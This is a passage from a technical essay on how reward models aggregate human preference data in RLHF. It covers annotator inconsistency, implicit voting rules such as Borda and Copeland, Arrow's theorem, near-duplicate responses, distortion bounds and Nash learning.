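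People in this test repeated their earlier answers about as often as different annotators agree with each other. Suppose each person has a fixed preference and reports it correctly 80% of the time. Two reports from the same person match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Reports from two people with the same preference would also match 68% of the time. Annotators could therefore agree only about 70% of the time without any real difference of opinion. Ten people are too few to settle how often people repeat their answers, and the rate may well differ for other tasks. But without an estimate of that rate, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement in a dataset is genuine.

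Ghafouri and colleagues use research on surveys and decision-making to explain why answers may be unstable. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave only weakly related answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically, and annotators who must choose between two responses don't have that option.

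A constructed preference is one that people form while answering, using whatever considerations come to mind. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told it has a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. They may also choose A over B and then give B the higher score. Such answers contain some information about what a person cares about, but a different wording could have changed them.

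Repeating a question can expose both of these problems. It can't expose the differing readings of "helpful" described earlier, because annotators who interpret the word differently can each give stable answers. To detect those differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups.

Some of the instability is visible while people annotate. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of responses. Those who went back and forth between the two at least twice disagreed with other annotators more often, which the researchers interpret as indecision.

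An annotator may also be undecided because both responses are fine. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, instead of making them pick one. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority approval, so training towards a single winner would discard the other approved responses.

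That figure mainly shows that people accept many responses when they don't have to choose between them. Participants accepted about 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, around 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The result therefore can't establish that the extra responses reflect shared cultural views, although some participants' written reasons suggest that they do. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

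### Testing annotators for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted an inconsistency whenever an annotator scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation in the annotators' own shifts. More than 5% of annotators in each dataset were inconsistent at least once.

The number of inconsistencies depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. Their closer study of PRISM starts from 136 inconsistent pairs, but in an appendix they use a much larger pool and find about 24,000, or 55% of the similar pairs in it. PRISM participants rated several answers to the same message, so the larger pool probably includes many pairs in which one answer was better than the other, and a 15-point gap between those answers is not an inconsistency.

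Identical items provide a cleaner test. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had rated the same answer from the same model to the same message more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
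| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a remark about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they show that large swings happen but not how often. The classification is also the researchers' own interpretation. They labelled a case a non-attitude largely because they could think of no plausible preference about such content, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries ended up in that category. Participants also rated answers alongside others, so a greeting may score lower next to a better one.

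In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the team compared seven pairs of similar prompts. A single researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. On these, 16.7% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The dataset already excluded people who had failed attention checks, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation. However, some annotators may have seen a difference between the prompts that the researcher did not.

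The paper's most prominent results concern verdicts on harm. For each annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation expected in random sets of that person's ratings. Annotators with below-median ratios, whom they call more consistent, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. They conclude that inconsistency makes pooled verdicts more permissive.

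This measure uses ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Suppose one annotator rates three self-harm prompts 90 each, while another rates them 20, 60 and 90 according to how dangerous each seems. The second annotator's scores vary more and have a lower average, but neither person has been inconsistent. PluriHarms deliberately includes milder and more serious versions of the same themes, so the 13-point difference could partly reflect whether people judge by topic or by detail.

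The team also simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if a majority scored it above the midpoint. The paper says that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix reports that 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 verdicts flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. Only the combined count, 28 of 150, comes close to 18.6%. Since the dataset contains so many borderline prompts, some verdicts would probably flip with any change of panel. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

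### Random and directional instability

Reward models already allow for some noise, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives the lower-scoring response a chance of being chosen. A more elaborate noise model might account for these problems. If an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, for instance, the model could record a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues think this approach is often right for constructed preferences, but they argue that it would not distinguish a weak preference from no preference or a reaction to the wording. These errors follow patterns that a noise model would have to represent explicitly.

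Their answer allows for better noise models, but these would need data that most datasets lack. With one label per comparison, we can't tell whether the annotator would choose the same response again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project.

Random instability affects a ranking relatively little, because errors in opposite directions cancel when scores are averaged. Two of the equivalent PluriHarms prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app. Although 22% of annotators scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart, the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3.

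Errors in how people report their preferences distort the apparent split of opinion. If 90% of people prefer A and everyone reports their preference correctly 80% of the time, A will receive 74% of the choices (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The minority would appear to be 26% instead of 10%, and asking more people would not correct the figure.

Directional instability affects the ranking as well. On the two reactor prompts, about as many annotators, 24%, gave scores more than 30 points apart, but most of the movement was in one direction. The averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and a larger panel would only measure that 15-point difference more precisely. Developers can cancel some directional effects. For example, if annotators tend to favour whichever response comes first, showing the responses in random order balances the effect, although *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no such tendency. Effects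 of wording are harder to cancel because developers must first know which wordings matter. They can't find this out by repeating an item, since an annotator who reacts to an alarming phrase may react the same way both times.

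## The voting rule inside reward-model training

Even if every annotator had a clear and stable ranking of the possible responses, a reward model would still have to turn those rankings into one score per response. Any way of doing this is a voting rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five annotators and three responses, R, G and B. From best to worst, two annotators rank them R, G, B, and the other three rank them B, R, G. If each annotator compares every pair, they make 15 choices in total.

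| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| R against B | B wins 3–2 |
| B against G | B wins 3–2 |
| R against G | R wins 5–0 |

Three of the five annotators rank B first, so B beats each of the others head to head and is the majority winner. But R wins seven of its ten comparisons, while B wins six and G wins two. A reward model fitted to these 15 choices scores R highest.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

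The Borda score of a response is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. In the example it is 70% for R, 60% for B and 20% for G. A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any score, separately from the others. Halpern and colleagues' short proof goes roughly as follows.

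1. Consider what happens to the average loss if the score of one response, y, rises slightly. On each comparison between y and some other response z, the loss changes in proportion to the predicted chance that y wins minus the share of annotators who actually prefer y.
2. At the best fit, these differences must average out to zero over all of y's comparisons. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by moving y's score. The average win rate that the model predicts for y is therefore equal to y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
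3. A higher score raises the predicted chance of beating every opponent, so it also raises the predicted average win rate. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse.

The proof counts a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, so that all responses face the same opponents. For the five annotators, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for R, 1.24 for B and 0 for G, which lead to these predictions:

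| Preference | Annotators | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| R over B | 40% | 58% |
| B over G | 60% | 78% |
| R over G | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the model predicts the wrong majority between R and B. But the averages are right. For instance, R's predicted win rate is 70%, the average of 58% and 82%.

Zermelo found the equation from step 2 in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, although they and several later writers assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Anderson and colleagues stated the result about rankings in close to its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Reinforcement learning then increases the probability of R by a larger factor than that of B.

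### What the rule favours

R is the first or second choice of every annotator, while B is the first choice of three and the last choice of two. The Borda count favours responses that everybody ranks fairly high over responses that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that assistants may seem like "the safe average" partly because of the loss function, not only because of deliberate safety training. This is a plausible prediction from the theory, but bland answers could just as well come from the instructions given to annotators or from the example answers used in post-training.

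Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is also its average percentile across people's individual rankings. Someone who would be very upset to get their lowest-ranked response therefore has the same influence as someone who would barely mind. Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority need this information badly. The reward model learns to score responses higher when they leave it out, although including it would do more good on average.

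A simulation in the same paper uses responses numbered from 0 to 1, each with an average value equal to its number. Responses below 0.8 are worth the same to everyone, while those from 0.8 upwards are divisive, worth double their number to half of people and nothing to the other half. Response 1 has the highest average value, but its Borda score is 0.55, the same as that of response 0.45. The fitted reward model closely matched the Borda scores.

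Borda scores and average values give the same order if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response. When the two orders differ, the average isn't obviously the better guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a system that gives more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous if a small group holds extreme views.

### Hidden context and jailbreaks

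The Pell Grant example is a case of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes the annotator's income, random slips, the day of the week and the criterion the annotator was applying. The reward model pools over all of these just as it pools over people.

They tested this on Anthropic's data for training a helpful and harmless assistant. Annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The team trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves without labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison. Each model then scored one safe and one harmful response to each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

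| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row comes from a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range because the two halves of the data conflict on it. Cautious scoring uses a value near the bottom of the range (the first percentile), so these responses get low scores. Estimating ranges did not help without cautious scoring. When responses were scored by the average of their range, the model favoured the harmful response 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary combined model did.

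The experiment shows that a single score can hide a conflict that matters for safety. It is weaker evidence about the Borda count, since almost any compromise between the two criteria would probably have produced a result between 3.7% and 52.4%. The experiment also tested reward models, not assistants trained with them. Cautious scoring is a different voting rule, under which the lowest score from any criterion or person comes close to being a veto. That seems sensible for dangerous requests, but it would be a strange way to settle a disagreement about tone.

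### How a losing response can decide the winner

None of the five annotators ranks G first, but the winner depends on whether G is included. If the developer leaves G out, the only comparison is between R and B, which B wins 3–2. With G included, R wins overall because it beats G 5–0, while B beats G only 3–2.

The result also depends on how often G appears. A Borda score is an average over the responses the annotators compared, and in RLHF a language model usually writes those responses. Against G, R's win rate is 0.4 higher than B's (1 − 0.6). When R and B are compared with each other, R's win rate is 0.2 lower (0.4 − 0.6). If R and B appear equally often, R scores higher than B only when G appears more than half as often as either of them. The same five annotators, with the same opinions, would produce a reward model that favours B if the responses came from a model that rarely writes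 G.

Voting theorists call the condition that fails here independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, shows that when there are three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while satisfying this condition, respecting unanimous preferences and avoiding a dictator whose ranking always prevails. The Borda count respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence.

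Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats the theorem as a fundamental limit on building AI systems through a democratic process. He adds Amartya Sen's theorem on individual rights. If a rule accepts all possible preferences and respects unanimity, it can guarantee at most one person the final say over a matter of their own.

This seems too pessimistic, because Arrow's theorem shows that every rule fails for some pattern of rankings, not that the pattern is common. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, for example, the Borda count would agree with the majority on every pair. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to methods that measure how strongly people feel. And it concerns rules that produce one fixed ranking, whereas a language model can give different answers on different occasions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour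 a randomised rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions and that a method called Nash learning approximates. Dai and Fleisig warn that voting theory and RLHF deal with different problem settings, which affects how the classic results carry over. Arrow's theorem does imply that a developer who removes G's influence will have to give up something else.

Because other responses affect the result, annotators also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of B's three supporters pretend to prefer G to R, R's total falls from seven wins to five, and B comes first with six. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this weakness. It is probably a minor problem with paid annotators, who rarely know what else is in the dataset and have little to gain. It could be more serious when a company trains on feedback from users who want to influence how the model behaves.

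### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in several slightly different ways, and this can change the winner too, even if no annotator's opinion changes. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of B to the original responses, and annotators are evenly split between the four versions. If a tie between two versions counts as half a win for each annotator, each version of B has 13.5 wins and R has 13, so B comes first. Adding three paraphrases of R instead also puts B first, by 15 to 14.5, because a smaller share of each R version's comparisons are now against G. Adding three paraphrases of G to the original responses would increase R's lead.

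Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a test for avoiding this. When a developer adds a near-copy of a response, the two should get almost the same reward, and all other rewards should hardly change. They prove that the standard method fails this test and propose a weighted version that passes. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so four versions of B would share roughly the weight that B had alone. The weighted method multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

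The weighted method would put R first again in the example, however many paraphrases of B there were. It removes the effect of duplicates but not of G, which isn't a paraphrase and so keeps its full weight. Halpern and colleagues also point out that the method depends on how the developer measures closeness. Two medical answers that differ by the word "not" are close by most measures of wording, but treating them as duplicates would be a serious mistake.

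### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers train on majority labels instead of the split, which changes the voting rule. In the example, B's two narrow wins now count as much as R's unanimous win over G. Ranking responses by how many others they beat is called Copeland's rule. B beats two, R beats one and G beats none, so B ranks first.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that a reward model fitted to majority labels follows Copeland's rule. This rule always ranks the majority winner first if there is one, so B would win no matter how often G appeared. The drawback is that the size of a majority no longer matters, so a 5–0 result has no more influence than a 3–2 result.

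Xiao and colleagues argue in the same paper that ordinary RLHF often respects majorities even without this step. When each comparison has only one annotator, as most did for InstructGPT, every result is effectively 1–0. They prove that in this case, if one response beat all of its rivals, the reward model ranks it first. They offer this to explain why RLHF works well in practice although it fails most of voting theorists' tests. They call this respect for majorities "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of annotation and would disappear if developers collected several labels per comparison and fitted them separately.

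The problem with this defence is that each "majority" is one person. Suppose the developer picks one of the five annotators at random for each pair in the example. R always beats G. B beats both rivals 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and R beats both rivals 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, each response wins once and all three get the same score. B, the true majority winner, therefore comes first less often than R. The theorem guarantees that the reward model matches the choices in the dataset, which may be quite different from what most annotators would have chosen. Real reward models also give similar scores to similar responses across thousands of prompts, so the single labels probably average out into percentages again, which brings back the Borda count.

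### Counting agreements instead of fitting percentages

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep the original labels and change the loss. They start from a problem with the standard method. When rewards are weighted sums of a response's features and the differences in features between responses are normally distributed, the method gives more weight to the preferences of people whose choices are less predictable.

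The sign estimator fits scores whose order matches as many of the recorded choices as possible, ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. In the five-annotator example, the order B, R, G agrees with 11 of the 15 choices and R, B, G with ten, so B comes first. Aouad and colleagues prove that this method recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that assumption, the response with the higher average utility also gets most of the choices in any pair.

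To test the method, they used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 people, based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. The simulated people judged 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They represented preferences as directions in a space of features and measured the angle between the direction each method learned and the true average direction.

| Method | Angle from the true average | Pairs ranked differently from the true average |
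|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63° | 12% |
| Sign estimator | 41° | 8% |

The simulated preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. But one language model simulated all 200 people, who may have been more alike than real annotators, or may have differed in simpler ways, and an angle of 41° is still a large error.

The sign estimator doesn't help in the case that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate it, where 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The standard method picks the majority's option however much the minority would lose. If people with the slight preference choose that option 73% of the time, their choices alone give it just over 51% of the total (0.7 × 0.73), so the sign estimator would pick it too. The symmetry assumption rules out this kind of population, but the Pell Grant example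 is about a minority with strong preferences.

### When the model can't fit every score

The Borda result assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model calculates all of its scores from one set of parameters, so changing one score usually changes others. The model can therefore violate a basic requirement of voting rules, that if everyone prefers one response to another, the group should too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this can happen in linear reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of its fixed features.

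*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example with one annotator. Suppose the two features are completeness and courtesy, and the annotator cares twice as much about courtesy.

| Response | Completeness | Courtesy | Value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The annotator ranks X first, then Z, then Y. Suppose the overall size of the reward model's two weights is limited, so that a larger weight on one feature means a smaller weight on the other. A large weight on completeness puts X far ahead of both other responses, which reduces the loss on two of the three comparisons. A large weight on courtesy would mainly help the model rank Z above Y, where the difference is tiny. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on completeness and ranks Z below Y, although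 the only annotator prefers Z.

Disagreement among annotators can keep the weights small, as an explicit limit would, because a large score gap in either direction increases the loss when people are divided over a pair. In the construction by Ge and colleagues, two groups disagree about almost everything, but both prefer one of two nearly identical responses to the other. The disputed comparisons involve large differences in features and mostly determine the fitted weights. The unanimous preference has very little effect on the loss, and the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order.

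Majority labels solve only part of this problem. Ge and colleagues show that training on these labels makes a linear reward model follow the majority's ranking whenever some set of weights can express it. But any linear rule that uses only majority results can still reverse a unanimous preference. Their alternative adapts Copeland's rule. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that can come first in these rankings, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills each later place the same way. Ge and colleagues present this as a theoretical result and don't claim that it would outperform existing methods.

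Adding a fixed amount of capacity to the reward model doesn't guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure remains possible for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably limited parameters. Their counterexamples become more elaborate as the models grow, and the one for polynomials of degree ten uses 112 carefully placed responses. Nobody has shown that such reversals are common in reward models with billions of parameters.

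Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters most when the "voters" are written principles, as in Constitutional AI. A hundred annotators will rarely all agree on a comparison, but one response can easily be both more helpful and less toxic than another, and rewarding the worse response would then clearly be a mistake. They suggest fixing the data rather than the model. For linear rewards, they prove that unanimity holds under suitable assumptions if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the differences are equally large. The majority's preference can still be overridden under these conditions, and real datasets are far from meeting them.

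A more flexible reward model also exposes disagreements that a cruder one would miss. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's avoidable error into an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. A model that can't distinguish R from B has to predict a 50–50 split between them, although 60% of annotators prefer B. The agreement cost arises because no single set of scores fits the pooled preferences. Even a model that can distinguish R, G and B can't match the 40%, 60% and 100% in the example. They prove that a more detailed representation reduces a lower bound on the embedding loss and, under mild assumptions, raises a lower bound on the agreement cost.

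In their experiments on three preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This probably reflects limited data or limited flexibility in how the representation is turned into scores, so it isn't a reason to prefer cruder models in general. With unlimited data and full flexibility, extra detail could never increase the total error, because the model could learn to give it no weight. Better models and more data can reduce the embedding loss almost to nothing, but the agreement cost comes from differences between annotators and will remain as long as everyone's preferences have to fit one score.

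## What pairwise votes leave out, and methods that try to recover it

A pairwise comparison records which of two responses a person prefers but not how much they prefer it. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 0.5 and response B at 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. A would win a vote by 60 to 40. But its average value is only 0.30, compared with 0.64 for B (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1), because the majority prefers A only slightly while the minority strongly prefers B.

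Averaging this way treats 0.4 as meaning the same for everyone. If a developer rescaled each person's values to 0 for the response they liked less and 1 for the one they liked more, A would be ahead by 0.60 to 0.40. Anyone who wants to maximise average utility has to choose a scale, so two developers with the same data on users' choices could pick different winners.

### How noise can reveal strength

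People's choices are partly random, and under some conditions the randomness contains information about strength. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that person's own values u:

P(choosing A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(u(A) − u(B))))

The inverse temperature, k, sets how closely choices follow values. With k at 1, people in the 60% group choose A only 52% of the time, because they value A just 0.1 more than B, while people in the 40% group choose B 73% of the time. B therefore wins about 58% of all comparisons. With k at 20, the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second almost always chooses B, so A wins about 53%. A overtakes B when k is about 16.

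This happens because the logistic curve is almost a straight line near its centre, where a gap ten times as large moves a person's choices about ten times as far from 50%. The pooled percentage therefore roughly follows the average gap there. Further out, the curve flattens, so once someone chooses B practically every time, a stronger preference for B adds almost no votes.

The noise has to depend on how much people care. If everyone reported their favourite correctly 80% of the time, however strong their preference, A would win 56% of comparisons whether the minority cared a little or a lot.

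Even when the formula is exactly right, win rates don't determine average values. With k at 20, A would also win 53% of comparisons in a population where everyone valued it 0.0057 more than B. A is better on average in that population, whereas B is better by 0.34 in the original one. A developer who collected one comparison from each person could not tell the two populations apart, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that different populations can produce identical win rates but different averages, unless choice probabilities depend linearly on the gap in value.

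### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a method achieves with unlimited comparisons. For a method that picked A in the example, the ratio would be 0.64 / 0.30, or about 2.1. A method's distortion is its largest such ratio for any population, so a method with a distortion of 1 would always achieve the best possible average utility.

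They prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

The proof uses a population in which a few people's strong preference offsets many people's weak one. Suppose k is 10 and there are many possible responses. About 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 95.2% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50–50. The special response is worth five times as much on average as any other (0.048 against 0.0095), but the data don't distinguish it from the rest, so a method can do no better than guessing.

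Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that bound when there is no limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point.

| k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning (best possible) | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit |
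|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large k, RLHF's distortion is at least about k, roughly double that of Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. The gap widens when there is a drift limit and the benchmark is the best model within that limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k, and can be arbitrarily large for a given k if the developer chooses which responses to pair in a correlated way.

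It is hard to say which row describes real annotators. In the October 2026 test of repeated choices, which had ten participants, people who had called one response "much better" chose it again 74% of the time. If their choices followed the formula, and "much better" typically meant half of the scale, k would be a little over 3 and the best possible distortion about 1.8. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the choices were less consistent than a k of 10 would predict.

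Gölz and colleagues point out that the results for RLHF without a drift limit also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes between language models. The leaderboard's top model could in theory be about k times less useful to the average user than another model on it.

### Where RLHF's largest losses come from

The exponential result depends on an extreme case, which an example with three responses can illustrate. Nearly everyone values an excellent response at 1, a mediocre one at 0.1 and a niche one at 0, but two people in 10,000 value the niche response at 1 and the others at 0. With k at 10, both weaker responses almost always lose to the excellent one, but the niche response beats it slightly more often than the mediocre one does (about 2.5 times in 10,000, compared with 2.2) because its two supporters reliably choose it.

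If nearly all comparisons involve the excellent response, the reward model scores the niche response above the mediocre one. This does no harm as long as the assistant can give the excellent response. But if the starting model hardly ever writes it, and the drift limit prevents training from making it common, training has to favour one of the other two. The niche response has the higher score, although its average value is 500 times lower than the mediocre one's. This requires the excellent response to appear in the comparisons about 21,000 times as often as either of the others, even though the starting model almost never produces it.

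*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. It studies a version of RLHF that clips rewards, capping extreme scores. In a representative case, the distortion of this method is on the order of k × B, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the preference data and its frequency in the starting model's outputs. Because B is a logarithm, a ratio of 20,000 requires a B of only about 10. When the two distributions match, the distortion is on the order of k, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

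Both papers assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, each with their own values. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over every combination of preference data and starting model, and explicitly leave open what happens when the data and model match. Oko and colleagues limit the mismatch between the two and clip the rewards. Their assumptions seem closer to InstructGPT, whose annotators compared responses written by the model the team was training. They may fit less well when a developer reuses a dataset of responses from many other models.

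However, RLHF can still serve users poorly when the distributions match. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the model as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model", a stronger claim than the theorem supports. When k is 10, even the best possible method may achieve only a fifth of the highest achievable average utility. The theorem also concerns the average across users, so a minority could do badly under a model with low distortion.

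### Circular majorities and Nash learning

Votes can also fail to produce a winner at all. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as follows, from best to worst:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Annotator 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Annotator 3 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose three annotators each rank responses X, Y and Z consistently, but X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. Whichever response is chosen, a majority prefers one of the others. A reward model gives all three the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, although the real splits are all two to one. Equal scores also mean that training leaves the relative probabilities of X, Y and Z as they were in the starting model. Those probabilities therefore still reflect patterns in the pre-training text, even though the annotators had fairly definite views.

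A maximal lottery gives each response a probability instead of picking a single winner. The probabilities are chosen so that if one response were drawn from this lottery and one from any other, the other lottery's response would not win more than half the votes on average. For the three annotators, each response gets a probability of one third. The probabilities also depend on the size of the majorities. If X beat Y by 60–40, Y beat Z by 60–40 and Z beat X by 70–30, the lottery would be 25% X, 50% Y and 25% Z, and each response would win exactly half the votes on average against a response drawn from it.

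Nash learning applies this idea to a language model. The developer first trains a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts how often people prefer the first, so it can represent preference cycles, which single scores can't. The developer then trains the assistant to write responses that beat those of an opponent, usually built from earlier versions of the assistant. The goal is an assistant that no opponent could beat more than half the time. Training penalizes both the assistant and its opponent for moving away from the starting model.

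At that point, the Nash-trained model wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. To turn this into a guarantee about average utility, Gölz and colleagues take utilities between 0 and 1 and bound the logistic curve with straight lines of two slopes, the curve's slope at the centre and its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1. If a model wins half of its comparisons with the best alternative, its average utility can be lower by at most a factor equal to the ratio of these slopes, which is the distortion formula given earlier. The proof for RLHF has to go through a comparison with the average response in the data, so the ratio enters twice and the upper bound is its square.

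The guarantee covers the worst case, but Nash learning doesn't recover strength of preference in general. With k at 20 in the original example, A wins 53% of comparisons, so Nash learning without a drift limit always picks A and achieves 0.30 instead of 0.64. It doesn't reproduce the distribution of opinion either. If there is a majority winner, the maximal lottery always picks it, whether the majority is 53% or 95%. Of the possible meanings of group judgement, it comes closest to the majority's verdict, extended to cases where majority preferences form a cycle. Halpern and colleagues add that exact duplicates of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-duplicates can.

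### Losing strength without any disagreement

Strength of preference can matter even if there is only one annotator. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat the questions that a model receives as voters and its ways of answering them as candidates. They assume that a model can't always recognise which strategy suits which question, so it has to use one strategy for many questions. Their introductory example has three questions and three strategies. The values below are one set that fits it:

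| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy 3 has the highest total, though it isn't the best on any question. A perfectly accurate annotator who compares answers question by question would give strategy 1 the most Borda points, and strategy 1 would also win every majority vote. Strategy 1 wins narrowly on the first two questions and fails completely on the third, but each comparison counts the same, whatever the margin.

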